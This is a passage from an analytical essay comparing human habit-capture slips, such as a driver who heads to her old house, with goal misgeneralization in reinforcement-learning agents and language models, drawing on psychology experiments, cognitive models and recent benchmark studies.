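The charge is fair against the general claim that every action has some goal, but less fair against a claim about a particular goal, stated in advance. Suppose the claim is that people return to an old house because they still value being there. Then people who loved their old house should make this error more often than people who hated theirs, given equal practice on the route and equal distraction. If both groups made it equally often, that would be evidence against this version of the goal view. A defender could still say that both groups had the goal of finishing a familiar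 journey, but that would be a different claim that needs its own test.

The method of agents and devices is a partial remedy, because an observer who allows for endless possible goals must start by giving each one a very low probability.

Explanations in terms of triggered responses can also become too easy to defend against contrary evidence. When people in an experiment stop a trained behavior as soon as the rewards stop, one can always say that they suppressed the habit. Wood and colleagues say this about some experiments, but they also tested the idea by looking for a delay.

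### Slow answers after the rules changed

They took their data from *Kicking the habit*. In its three studies, participants saw pictures of fruit and learned whether to press a left or right key for each to earn points. After extensive training, they were told that the responses that had earned points no longer would, and that the other responses now would. Participants adjusted flexibly, even on the incongruent items, a set of pictures designed to encourage habits. De Houwer and colleagues took this as evidence that the participants had been pursuing points all along.

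Wood and colleagues reasoned that people might have had to hold back the old response before pressing the correct key, which would have slowed them down. They obtained the unreported response times from all three studies and analysed the 36 trials after the change. They compared the incongruent items with the other two types, leaving out 93 very slow responses, about 3 per cent of the total. Including those responses did not change the findings.

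People were slower on the incongruent items, by about 207 milliseconds at the start. The estimated effect was 103.54 milliseconds (95 per cent confidence interval 64.40 to 142.68), which is half the gap because the analysis coded the incongruent items as 1 and the others as −1. The gap shrank by about 5.7 milliseconds with each trial, so it had almost disappeared by the 36th. Wood and colleagues conclude that the old responses still came to mind after they had stopped earning points, and that practice with the new rules gradually removed the delay.

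This conclusion may be wrong because the model covers only the trials after the change, and the incongruent items may have been harder from the beginning. If so, people would have been slower on them for a reason unrelated to habit, and practice could have closed the gap anyway. Wood and colleagues mention other weaknesses, including that participants had practised every type of item extensively and may have formed habits for all of them.

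A separate experiment by Luque and colleagues deals better with the worry about difficulty by comparing training conditions. People responded more slowly for devalued outcomes after more training, more time pressure or larger rewards during learning, all of which should strengthen a habit.

The other problem affects both experiments. A delay suggests that something was competing with the correct response, but it doesn't show whether that was a response with no goal behind it or a leftover goal. If the professor had a leftover goal of using the old door, setting it aside could take time too.

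De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) called the re-analysis misleading and said that a more detailed analysis of the same data supports goal-based explanations. They also said that Wood and colleagues had dismissed such explanations too easily and had used the word "habit" ambiguously. In their view, the dispute is about how far habitual behaviour depends on stimulus-response links and how far on representations of goals. That is a question of degree, and Wood and colleagues had also warned against treating behaviour as either completely goal-directed or completely unaffected by goals.

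*Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* later restated the case for triggered responses in slightly weaker terms, saying that the activation of a habit does not depend strongly on motivation. Motivation may therefore still have some influence.

### When habit chooses the goal

Both sides mostly treat habits as producing actions, such as walking to a door. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposes that habit can also select a goal, which the person then pursues by flexible planning.

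Kool, Cushman and colleagues (2018) explain why it would be useful to select goals by habit. A person could pursue a huge number of goals at any moment, and working out the likely benefit of each would take far too long. It is quicker to store how rewarding each goal has been in similar situations and pick one with a high stored value. In their example, a journalist has to find out what has happened, get interviews and write a draft every working day. These goals were worthwhile yesterday and will be again today, so habit can select them. But interviewing a president takes different steps from interviewing a dissident, so the journalist still has to plan how to achieve each goal.

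In this field, "model-free control" means using stored values, and "model-based control" means planning with knowledge of what leads to what. Cushman and Morris needed an experiment that could distinguish a stored value for a goal from a stored value for an action. In one version, participants chose between two actions drawn from a set of four. Each action usually led to one of two states, blue or red, and actions 1 and 3 both usually led to blue. All four actions had the same low probability of leading to a green state instead.

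Suppose someone chooses action 1, presumably aiming for blue, but lands on green and gets a reward there. Next time, the choice is between action 3 and an action that usually leads to red. A planner who understands the task should ignore the reward. If p is the probability of the usual result and V is the value of a state, the two actions are worth

action 3 = p × V(blue) + (1 − p) × V(green)

red action = p × V(red) + (1 − p) × V(green)

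The green term is the same in both, so it cancels out when one compares them. A habit attached to actions wouldn't help either, because the reward would strengthen only action 1, which isn't available. But if the reward raised the stored value of aiming for blue, the person should now favour action 3. The three kinds of learner therefore make different predictions about what a reward after "action 1, then green" will do:

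| What guides the choice | Action 1 next time | Action 3 next time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning from the known probabilities | No change | No change |
| A stored value for each action | More likely | No change |
| A stored value for each goal | More likely | More likely |

Participants in several experiments did become more likely to choose the different action that led to the same goal. Kool and colleagues take this as evidence that habit had assigned value to the goal. The participants still needed to know which action led to blue, so their choices combined habit with a small amount of planning.

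Some participants may have wrongly thought that aiming for blue had caused the reward, and so chosen action 3 deliberately. The goal was also just a coloured state one step away, and the participants had no intention that conflicted with it. So the experiments make habitual goal selection plausible but don't show that it can override what someone has already decided to do.

Kool and colleagues also discuss evidence that people combine habit and planning in the opposite order. In a task with three steps, participants seemed to plan through the second step and rely on stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on stored values for the second step too. A driver who worked this way might plan her exit from the office car park and then turn left at the junction because turning left had always gone well. She would have a stored value for the turn but no goal of reaching the old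 house.

### A test of goal habits

A more recent experiment tested whether a habitually chosen goal is also hard to give up. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, asked 86 people to judge fields of coloured, moving shapes. On each trial, a polygon in the middle of the screen indicated whether to report the main colour, the main shape or the direction of movement. All three rules used the same two keys, so a preference for a rule couldn't simply be a preference for a key.

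For each participant, the researchers picked one rule at random and rewarded correct answers 85 per cent of the time under that rule and 15 per cent of the time under the other two. After six blocks and a six-minute break, participants did two more blocks, knowing they could no longer earn anything.

They remained better at the rule that had paid well. Their odds of answering correctly were 1.15 times as high as under the other rules, and their responses were 1.73 per cent faster. These effects are small. Someone who was right 75 per cent of the time under the other rules would be right about 77.5 per cent of the time under the high-paying one, and a response that normally took a second would be about 17 milliseconds faster.

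If the favoured rule had become a goal habit, people should also have found it harder to use another rule when the favoured one was also in use. To check this, the researchers arranged the trials in short runs that used only two of the three rules, so they could compare performance on the same rule in runs with and without the favoured one. They found no reliable loss of flexibility.

This is evidence against the strongest version of habitual goal selection, and it matters for capture errors because the driver's old goal might interfere with her new one. But the polygon reminded participants which rule to use on every trial, whereas the driver has to remember the new house herself. A goal habit might interfere more when nothing on the road prompts the right goal. The experiment also trained people for hours rather than years.

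### What each account means for the label

Of the three accounts, habitual goal selection fits goal misgeneralization best. Over six years, going to the old house after work acquired a high stored value, and it kept that value after the move. The driver would still have been able to plan and follow a route, but she would now be using that skill to reach the wrong destination. However, this account has the least direct support as an explanation of capture errors. It fits the driver only if she was using her knowledge of the roads to get to the old house, and much of the evidence on practised routes suggests that she may have been repeating turns instead.

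It also fits the errand case less well. A habit may have selected the goal of going home, but that goal wasn't outdated, because home was still a good place to go that evening. The error was leaving out the shop.

A residual goal also fits the label of goal misgeneralization, though the person has the right goal as well, since the professor turned towards the open door as soon as he noticed his mistake. Shah and colleagues don't say that a system must have only one goal, so having both goals doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization. But the CoinRun agent showed no sign of also having the goal of getting the coin, while the professor erred by acting on the wrong one of his two goals.

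If the surroundings triggered the response directly, it had no goal behind it that could have been wrong. The driver's error could still count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition if she met their other conditions. If that label seems misleading for her, it could also be misleading for the CoinRun agent, whose tendency to move right might also be a learned response to what is on the screen.

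## Which part failed, the belief, the intention or the control of action

The driver who has moved could have ended up outside her old house in at least three ways. She might have believed during the drive that she still lived there. She might have known that she had moved but somehow set the old house as her destination. Or she might have intended to go to the new house all along but failed to override a practised routine. Someone following her car couldn't tell which of these had happened, but each calls for a different remedy.

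### What better information would repair

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain why capability failure and goal misgeneralization need separate names by comparing how each responds to the same fix. They consider a policy that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next situation from the previous situation and action. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward in a situation. If the policy fails because it predicts the next situation badly, a better transition model would probably help. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model could do harm, because the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

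One of their examples, from the same study as CoinRun, is an agent that earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agent kept collecting keys even though it could not use most of them. More accurate information about where the keys were would presumably have led it to collect even more.

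Suppose the driver's car now shows live traffic information. If the old house has become her destination, the information will help her get there sooner. If she is only repeating the usual turns, it will make no difference unless it catches her attention. If she falsely believes she still lives at the old house, it will also help her get there sooner, but correcting that belief would send her to the right place.

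So the result depends on which piece of information one improves. A planner that aims to be at home but has stored the wrong address needs a better model of the world. By Ngo and colleagues' reasoning, its error is therefore a capability failure, even though its driving would look just like competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Why a slip is not a false belief

Amaya argues that people who slip don't have false beliefs of this kind. In his version of the moved-house case, the driver is on the way back from returning the rental truck, and so almost certainly knows about the move.

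Amaya's main argument is that a belief affects many different actions, because people combine it with whatever else they believe. Mehserle, the officer who drew his gun instead of his taser, knew that he carried the two weapons on opposite sides. If he had believed that the taser was on his right, he would also have been disposed to reach to his left for the gun. He also knew that he carried the taser for a cross-draw, so the same belief might have led him to reach for it with his left hand. Amaya thinks he was unlikely to do either, because people who slip almost always do something well practised, and these would have been new movements.

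The same test works for the driver. If she believed she lived at the old house, she would give that address to someone who called about a delivery, and she would wonder who was visiting if she saw a stranger's car in the driveway. Instead, she remembers that she has moved.

Amaya also notes that people who slip usually see at once that they knew better, whereas someone who finds out that a belief was false may defend it or reinterpret the evidence. Mehserle put his hands to his head and exclaimed that he had shot Grant. He did not claim that he had felt in danger or that the gun had gone off by accident.

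One could reply that the false belief was brief and affected only one action. Philosophers have argued that minds can be fragmented, so that a belief operates only in a narrow setting. Amaya accepts this but says such fragments tend to join up when the person gets the right information, because beliefs are supposed to be true and to fit together. Habits depend on past practice and don't adjust in this way.

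This doesn't rule out a driver having a false belief for ten seconds. But if the belief appears only at one junction, always supports taking the most practised turn and vanishes when she notices the error, it explains nothing that the habit doesn't already explain. A driver with serious memory loss who tries her key in her old front door is much more likely to have a false belief. Amaya also allows that an uncorrected slip can lead someone to form a belief that matches what they are doing, so the belief may sometimes result from the slip.

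### An intention with a part missing

Amaya also rejects the idea that a habit interferes with what the person is trying to do, as reading does in the Stroop task. Mehserle moved smoothly and showed no sign of also trying to reach for his left holster, and the driver doesn't drift towards the right-hand lane before turning left. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against false beliefs, because two responses could finish competing before any movement begins.

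A subtler suggestion is that the intention triggers the behaviour without shaping it. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who intends to let his falling partner go, and gets so nervous that he loosens his grip by accident. His intention caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Slips are different if the intention also shapes what people do. Amaya argues from the details of the Oakland case that it does, since Mehserle drew a weapon rather than something unrelated, such as his car keys.

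On Amaya's own account, the intention is active but under-specified. A person can usually carry out an intention in several ways and knows enough to pick the right one, but only some of that knowledge is active at the moment of acting. The active part rules out most wrong actions but not all, and habit determines which of the remaining actions the person takes. He compares this to reasoning by default, in which someone accepts the usual conclusion unless a reason against it comes to mind.

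For the driver who has moved, "drive home" may be active while "to the new address" is not. In the errand case, "drive home" is active while "by way of the shop" is not. Each driver is acting on part of the right goal, and her behavior fits that part. Neither has replaced the right goal with a wrong one.

Underspecified intentions are easy to confuse with underspecified training. The driver's training was underspecified because her six years of evenings fitted two goals, and paying attention on the night of the slip couldn't change that. Her intention was underspecified because of what was active in her mind at the junction, which a word from a passenger could have changed. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone who has run errands on half of all evenings has plenty of experience that separates "go home" from "go home by way of the shop", but can still leave work with only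 "go home" in mind.

Mylopoulos agrees that intentions shape slips but thinks an appeal to habits leaves too much unexplained. She asks which representations carry out an intention and how they can fail. She appeals to motor schemas, which store the general form of an action and leave details such as distance and force open until the person acts. In a habit intrusion, the wrong schema becomes active because the person has stopped attending to the task. In her example, someone goes to the kitchen sink to wash a dish and, lost in thought, washes their hands.

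She considers whether people might instead be failing to suppress the wrong schema, but finds the evidence for lapsed attention stronger. Manly and colleagues asked people to press a key for every digit they saw except 3. Performance was related to how many everyday slips people reported. When the researchers made the test demand less sustained attention, for example by putting less time between the 3s, it no longer distinguished people who reported many slips from those who reported few. People still had to hold back on every 3, so suppression alone doesn't seem to explain the relationship. This is evidence about which people tend to slip, and it doesn't establish what happened in any particular slip.

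Part of an intention could be inactive because attention has lapsed, so Amaya and Mylopoulos may be describing the same failure at different levels. Both place the failure between an adequate intention and the action. Two computer models make this account more precise.

### A runway the controller knows is closed

At NASA, Freed, Remington and Johnston (1996), in *Using Simulation to Predict Human Habit-capture Errors*, described a simulated air traffic controller intended to predict the errors that particular procedures and equipment would encourage. They count a habitual action as a capture only if the person could have remembered or perceived something showing that it conflicted with their current goals. Four conditions make one more likely:

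- Nothing easily visible at the moment of decision marks the conflict.
- The person was too busy to take in the relevant information properly when it first appeared.
- The person has had few reminders since then.
- The person is busy when deciding, which leaves less time to remember.

The driver who has moved meets most of these. The junction looks as it always did, little at the office reminds her of the new house, and she is thinking about a meeting. But she did take in that she was moving.

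Freed and Remington, in *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments*, explain the mechanism in more detail. They assume that a person can retrieve only one item from memory at a time, so that each retrieval delays others. Relying on a default assumption takes no time and uses no memory. In their hypothetical example, a controller guides planes to an airport with two parallel runways:

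1. The controller hears that the left runway has closed. The simulation stores this fact and, for the next ten minutes, makes the controller check the runway's status instead of assuming that it is open.
2. When a plane arrives, the controller follows a fixed procedure. It covers the number of planes approaching each runway, the speed, ease and safety of each choice, and whether each runway is open. During the ten minutes, the controller retrieves the closure from memory and chooses the right runway.
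3. The ten minutes run out. The controller goes back to assuming that both runways are open, as they nearly always are.
4. A heavy plane arrives. The left runway is longer and would normally be safer for it, so the controller sends the plane there.

In busy traffic, the controller would probably not make this error. Planes normally form two lines on the radar display, so a single line looks odd and prompts the controller to remember why. Each time the controller remembers, the ten minutes start again. In light traffic, no line forms to either runway, so nothing looks odd. Freed and Remington therefore suggest a warning symbol for a closed runway that appears only in light traffic, when the display has room for it and the controller most needs it.

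They think experience sets the length of the checking period close to its best value, which they approximate as EI = min(D, I), where D is how long the unusual condition should last and I is the expected time between reminders. If a closure should last three hours and a reminder usually comes every ten minutes, the period is ten minutes. That works well until no reminder comes for 25 minutes, and the controller relies on the default for the last 15.

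The moved-house case fits this quite well. The two miles before the junction look normal whichever house she is going to, and the stranger's car is the first thing on the old route that looks wrong. The car prompts her to remember the move, just as a missing line of planes prompts the controller's memory.

The example shows only that such a mechanism could produce capture errors. Freed and Remington built the skipped retrieval into the simulation and chose the ten minutes. They don't compare the results with real controllers' errors, but they cite a survey in which a high percentage of air traffic control errors involved failing to carry out an intention or to use updated information.

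In the simulation, the controller's goal never changes and the correct fact remains in memory. But the controller behaves as if the fact had never been there, which looks like a false belief from the outside. Telling the controller more about aircraft wouldn't help. A controller who was better at judging which planes need a long runway might even send more of them to the closed one. By Ngo and colleagues' test, this looks like goal misgeneralization, even though the controller only failed to retrieve a fact.

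### A network that makes coffee and tea

In many models of routine action, each task has its own unit, which activates units for the task's parts. A unit for making coffee, for instance, activates units for adding sugar and adding cream. *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004) illustrates a difficulty with these models using a waiter whose three regular customers take no sugar, one scoop and two scoops. A single unit for adding sugar can't vary the amount, but separate units for each version don't represent how much the versions have in common. The driver's two routes home present the same difficulty, because they share the first two miles.

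Their alternative is a neural network in which no unit represents a whole task. Its inputs describe the object in view and the object in hand, and its outputs are actions such as picking up, pouring or looking at the spoon. The 50 internal units between them also receive their own activity from the previous step, which gives the network a running record of what it has done, called its context. A simulated work surface changes after each action and supplies the next input.

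The network learned four versions of making instant coffee, one of which has 37 steps. Each version added the coffee first, then cream and sugar in either order, with sugar from a packet or a bowl. The network also learned two versions of making tea, which used the same steps for adding sugar as the coffee versions. Another 267 single-step examples taught it which actions were plausible with which objects, such as putting something down only when holding it. At each step, the network produced an action, and the learning algorithm adjusted the network's connections when that action differed from the correct one.

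The coffee and tea tasks began with the same objects in view. In some simulations, an extra input specified which drink to make, but only on the first step. After that, the network could use only the objects and its context. The driver is in much the same position if she decides where to go as she leaves work and must maintain that decision until the junction.

Botvinick and Plaut simulated distraction by adding random noise to the signals that carried context from one step to the next in their network. They used stronger noise to simulate brain damage that makes it hard to carry out everyday tasks with objects. Errors, such as adding sugar a second time after adding cream, tended to occur where one part of the task ended and another began. The network could also slip from making tea into making coffee, and did so more readily when it had practised making coffee more often.

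A simple calculation shows why practice should matter. Suppose the network has made coffee five times as often as tea and has just added sugar, a step in both tasks. If the degraded context still favours tea by three to one, the combined odds are five to three in favour of coffee, so adding cream is the better guess. For a driver who has made 1,500 trips to the old house and nine to the new one, the context would have to favour the new house by more than about 167 to one to make it the better guess. The network doesn't explicitly calculate odds, but it has learned from examples in which coffee was usually right.

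### Interrupting people who are making coffee

The network also led to the surprising prediction that distraction in the middle of a task such as adding cream should cause more errors than distraction near the end, even though the errors themselves come later. The steps for adding cream are the same whether or not the network has already added sugar. In the middle of those steps, its internal patterns for "sugar added" and "sugar not added" become more alike, and a little noise can turn one into the other. Near the end, the patterns separate again because the next action depends on the difference.

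In Norman's and Reason's accounts, people avoid slips by paying attention at critical points. This suggests that an interruption is most likely to cause a slip when it comes just before such a point.

Researchers tested this with 22 students, four of whom came back for a second session after making errors in the first. In each session, a student made 50 cups of instant coffee, varying the order of cream and sugar. On 80 per cent of the cups, the experimenter called "Freeze!" and gave the student a subtraction problem. The experimenter interrupted either just after the student poured in an ingredient or just after they stirred it in, which completed that part of the task.

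Students then started the wrong next part after 4.0 per cent of the interruptions in the middle, but only 0.9 per cent of those at the end. They made no such errors on the 270 uninterrupted cups in the analysis. The difference remained after the researchers left out cups on which students had also forgotten to stir or stirred twice.

This supports the idea that people lose track of context before they need it. However, there were only 23 errors, and five were reaches that students began and then corrected. The errors were also repetitions and omissions within one task rather than captures by a more practised task. Stopping to do arithmetic may also affect people differently from drifting into thought.

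If the result applies to driving, the dangerous stretch is the two miles that both routes share. A phone call that ended well before the junction could still cause a wrong turn. A passenger's question at the junction might do less harm. In Freed and Remington's simulation, by contrast, the fact stays in memory, and the failure occurs when the controller decides without retrieving it.

### Does the network have an intention to lose?

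The psychologists Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice had earlier built a model of coffee making with separate units for tasks and goals. In such a model, one can tell whether the unit for making tea switched off, which means the intention was lost, or stayed on but failed to control the units below it. In Botvinick and Plaut's network, a single pattern of activity represents the task, the current step and what has been done so far, so there may be no good answer to whether noise damaged the intention or the control of action.

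In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) object to the claim that goals play no causal role of their own in routine behaviour, and compare the network with their own model. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* similarly objects that the network can't account for how people direct their behaviour at goals. It also calls the way the network learned implausible and proposes learning from reward instead.

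Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial features of one implementation for fundamental problems with the theory. Cooper and Shallice rejected this reply, objected to several of the changes that Botvinick and Plaut proposed in response, and complained that nobody had checked how the changes would affect one another. They also returned to the question of how far the choice of training examples determined the network's errors.

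If the network makes coffee by mistake because its designers trained it mostly on coffee, it models the driver well only if her experience affects her in a similar way. The objection about goals seems more serious. The driver can say where she is going, change her mind halfway and work out a route she has never driven. A network that learns a fixed set of sequences can't do these things, so at best it models her routine.

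*The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) combines the two approaches. In it, intentions and the objects in view both influence routine actions, and learning gradually reduces the need for intentional control. This model fits the driver's case better than either earlier one, because she has an intention that could control the turn and a routine that normally makes that control unnecessary.

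### One label for the cause and another for the behaviour

Noise can make the network add cream to tea by damaging its record of the task context, which sounds like a capability failure. But the resulting behaviour can be a well-ordered piece of coffee making, which looks like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Both descriptions are accurate, and they conflict only if one label has to cover both the cause and the behaviour. With enough noise, the behaviour becomes disorganised too, so the same kind of damage can produce behaviour that fits either label.

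The same is probably true of the driver. Weak control over a routine is the best supported of the three explanations, and an under-specified intention is a likely reason for it. She was unable to keep acting on one detail for two miles, but she drove competently to the old house. Researchers who define goal misgeneralization by behaviour would look at the competent driving, while someone who wanted to prevent the error would need to know what failed.

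The distinction can also be unclear in planning agents. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) study agents in which a learned component proposes targets, or situations to aim for. It sometimes proposes targets the agent can't reach, and the agent may then act on them. They add a second component that learns to judge whether each target is feasible, so that the agent can reject those that aren't.

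In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) reports tests in a small grid world with a sword, a shield and a monster. About 3 per cent of the targets one planner proposed were permanently impossible, and about another 5 per cent were temporarily impossible. Adding a feasibility check made the agent choose such targets less often and improved its performance on tasks it hadn't trained on.

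Zhao argues that judging feasibility better reduces both capability failure and goal misgeneralization. An agent has to understand whether and how it could reach a target to judge it, which is a matter of competence. An agent that judges targets well is also less likely to favour a bad one, which affects what it aims for. Zhao makes this argument briefly in a discussion of related work, and the experiments don't measure the two effects separately.

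A feasibility check would have helped the professor who walked to a closed entrance, since he couldn't get in that way. It wouldn't have helped the driver who has moved, because she can still reach her old house. She would have needed to check whether it was still where she wanted to go.

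## What happens after the error in people, trained agents and language models

The driver who has moved doesn't check whether she wants to be at her old house until she sees a stranger's car in the drive. She then turns round, whereas the CoinRun agent carries on to the end of the level. The fact that she corrects her error doesn't by itself rule out goal misgeneralization.

### How people notice a slip

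People usually notice the error only when something looks wrong. The moved-house case is fairly easy to catch because other people live in the old house. In the errand case, the driver arrives at her own front door and nothing looks wrong, so she may not notice until she opens the fridge to get some milk. If someone else has bought milk, she may never notice. Amaya's office worker finished a whole salad before he remembered the milkshake.

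It is hard to say how often people catch their slips, because they can't report the ones they miss. Someone who makes 10 slips in a week and notices 9 would report the same number as someone who makes 18 and notices half.

In the coffee-making experiment, students corrected 5 of their 23 errors in mid-reach, so they noticed at least 22 per cent almost immediately. They may have noticed some of the other 18 a little later, but the experiment was designed to count errors, not to measure how many the students noticed.

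Noticing an error quickly doesn't always help. Mehserle put his hands to his head right after he fired, and the driver of the double-decker presumably knew something was wrong as soon as he hit the bridge, but by then the damage was done. The driver who has moved house loses little except time.

### An agent that could see its reward falling

The agent in the world of coloured spheres was better able to detect its error than the CoinRun agent, because it could observe the reward it had just received. Shah and colleagues tested it in a space 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres. During training, the expert bot sometimes dropped out partway through a run, so the agent learned to follow the bot and then remember the order of the spheres. The reward included no term for staying close to the bot, although a side task trained the agent to predict where the bot was.

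The researchers tested the agent with each of three partners: the expert, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They kept the partner present throughout and ran each pairing with 100 random seeds. With the anti-expert, the agent scored far worse than a random policy because it kept following its partner while its own reward fell.

The researchers wanted the agent to follow the anti-expert at first, notice that it had lost reward at a sphere, and start looking for the right order itself. They point out that this should have been straightforward in principle. The agent could see its reward fall, but its training partners had known the way, so it had little reason to learn that a loss meant it should stop following. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to be more selective.

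Similarly, someone only visiting the street would have no reason to react to the stranger's car. The driver stops when she sees it because she expects to find her own home there and knows where else to go.

### Does turning round change the label?

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by what a system does in the new situation, regardless of whether it later corrects itself. In Tree Gridworld, one of their examples, the agent cut down its forest but eventually learned to leave trees alone when three or fewer remained, and later when six or fewer remained. The forest then usually held between six and nine trees out of a possible ten. They still count the earlier deforestation as goal misgeneralization, so the driver's turning round doesn't by itself rule out the label.

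A quick correction can stop a failure from meeting the definition from Langosco and colleagues, which requires low reward. Suppose the driver earns a point for each quarter of an hour she spends at the new house between six and ten in the evening. If the slip delays her until a quarter to seven, she still earns 13 of the 16 points, which is not low. If she never noticed the slip, she would earn nothing. The correction makes this difference only if the scoring gives credit for arriving late.

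Self-correction matters much more for how dangerous an error is. The sphere agent's losses grow for as long as the run lasts, whereas the driver's stop growing soon after she notices her error. But correction limits the harm only while there is something left to save, and nothing was left in the version of Tree Gridworld where trees could not grow back.

Another proposal is that the driver, unlike a misgeneralized policy, has a second goal to return to. This seems right for the CoinRun agent, which showed no sign of pursuing the coin. It also seems right for the Tree Gridworld agent, which learned a new policy through further training and had no earlier habit of restraint to return to.

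That claim is false in general, though. A policy can have several goals, at least in the behavioural sense in which researchers attribute goals to it. The agent that collected too many shields also collected apples, which were part of its intended goal, and Brown and Young's agents kept preferences for an old goal alongside those for a new one. But none of these agents dropped one goal and took up another on discovering that the first was wrong. Language models are better suited to testing whether a system does this, because people can tell them the goal in words and they can often state it themselves.

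### "What's 6?"

An early example is Gopher, the model that output "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2. It had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In 2022, Shah and colleagues tested it on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. Every worked example in the prompts had two unknowns. Gopher performed well on expressions with one or three, producing a question about each unknown value before the answer. When there were no unknowns, it produced redundant questions, such as what 8 was in 9 − 8.

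Gopher gave the right answer in these cases once the user had replied. This may not have been a recovery, because a model with the unintended goal of asking at least one question first would also answer at that point. The driver's behaviour is easier to interpret, since someone who wanted to be at the old house would have no reason to leave it.

It is also possible that Gopher wasn't very good at the task. In one published transcript, the user asked for 6 + *u* and gave *u* as −4, and Gopher answered −4 instead of 2. A model that makes this sort of error might not reliably tell which symbols need a value. But Gopher handled three unknowns after seeing only examples with two, so it had learned more than a fixed script.

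Drawing on published work and interviews with six AI researchers, Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, raises a similar doubt, concluding that goal misgeneralization in general is often hard to distinguish from a capability failure. One of her examples is an image classifier that learned to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign of a malignant skin lesion. One could say that it was competently pursuing the wrong goal of finding rulers, or that it had lost the ability to detect malignancy on more varied images.

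Hadshar adds that researchers could observe only what these systems did, so the examples show that behaviour misgeneralized but not whether any system had learned a goal. She also mentions the reply that this distinction may not matter if a sufficiently capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal. That reply works better for judging risk than for comparing a model with a person, because the driver can tell us what she intended, and her turning round supports what she says.

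### Familiar answers to altered riddles

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The puzzle is how he does it, and the answer is that Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. Someone who still answers that Friday is the horse has made an error that looks very like a capture error. The two questions share most of their wording, as the two routes home share their first two miles, and the person gives the better-known answer despite the difference.

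For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of this kind and asked nine language models each question ten times. The models answered 84.9 per cent of the genuine riddles correctly, but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. In 90.8 per cent of their errors on the altered riddles, they answered as if there were a trick when the plain reading was enough.

The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it and the more often they got its altered version wrong. One would expect this if a practised response were intruding, and it is harder to explain if the altered questions were just confusing.

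The 100 people who took the same test did the opposite, getting 50.5 per cent of the genuine riddles right and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. The researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, so most of the remaining participants probably had no stored answer that could intrude. The result therefore doesn't show that people are less prone to capture. The participants also had no time limit, while the models answered without the long written reasoning that many of them can produce. A fairer test would use people who have told the joke about the horse for years and put them under mild time pressure.

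Newer models did not all do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell least between genuine and altered riddles, and it answered 91 per cent of all the questions correctly. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had one of the largest drops, but so did Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newer models tested. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found much the same weakness in eleven earlier models. They were nearly perfect on classic logic puzzles but did much worse than people once the puzzles changed, often confidently repeating a memorised solution that no longer fitted.

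### Models that notice the change and override it

Reasoning at length before answering should give a model more opportunity to notice that a familiar puzzle has changed, but *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can notice the change and still dismiss it. One of the paper's puzzles adapts a classic problem about a pair of rabbits that keep breeding, but makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A reasoning model decided that this must mean "temporarily infertile" and solved the classic problem. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and a model treated the statement as a typing error.

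To separate overriding a condition from misunderstanding it, the researchers had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judge whether the reasoning showed an understanding of the changed condition. They then calculated how often the answer was right in the attempts that did. The table gives the results, in per cent, on 80 altered puzzles for models that can answer with or without extended thinking.

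| Model | Took in the condition, thinking off | Took in the condition, thinking on | Right if it did, thinking off | Right if it did, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | 96.3 | 74.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2 | 97.4 | 74.2 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 | 94.1 | 70.1 | 69.4 |

With thinking on, the two Qwen models registered the condition more often but were only about half as likely to then give the right answer. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

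Like the driver, the model had the relevant information and failed to act on it. But the driver's knowledge was inactive at the junction, whereas the model's reasoning included the condition and explained it away. A closer human parallel is a driver who sees a "road closed" sign, decides that the workers forgot to take it down, and drives on. That driver has made a mistake rather than a slip, because the plan itself is wrong. The model made the same kind of error when it changed "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile".

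The difference also affects how well reminders work. Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B altered versions of hard mathematics problems, with a reminder that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. They tried three wordings of the reminder and measured the share of right answers among attempts in which the model took in the altered condition. That share rose from 33.3 per cent to between 38.2 and 45.3 per cent on 34 problems adapted from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 34.6 per cent to between 37.8 and 46.9 per cent on 50 problems from another set, MATH500.

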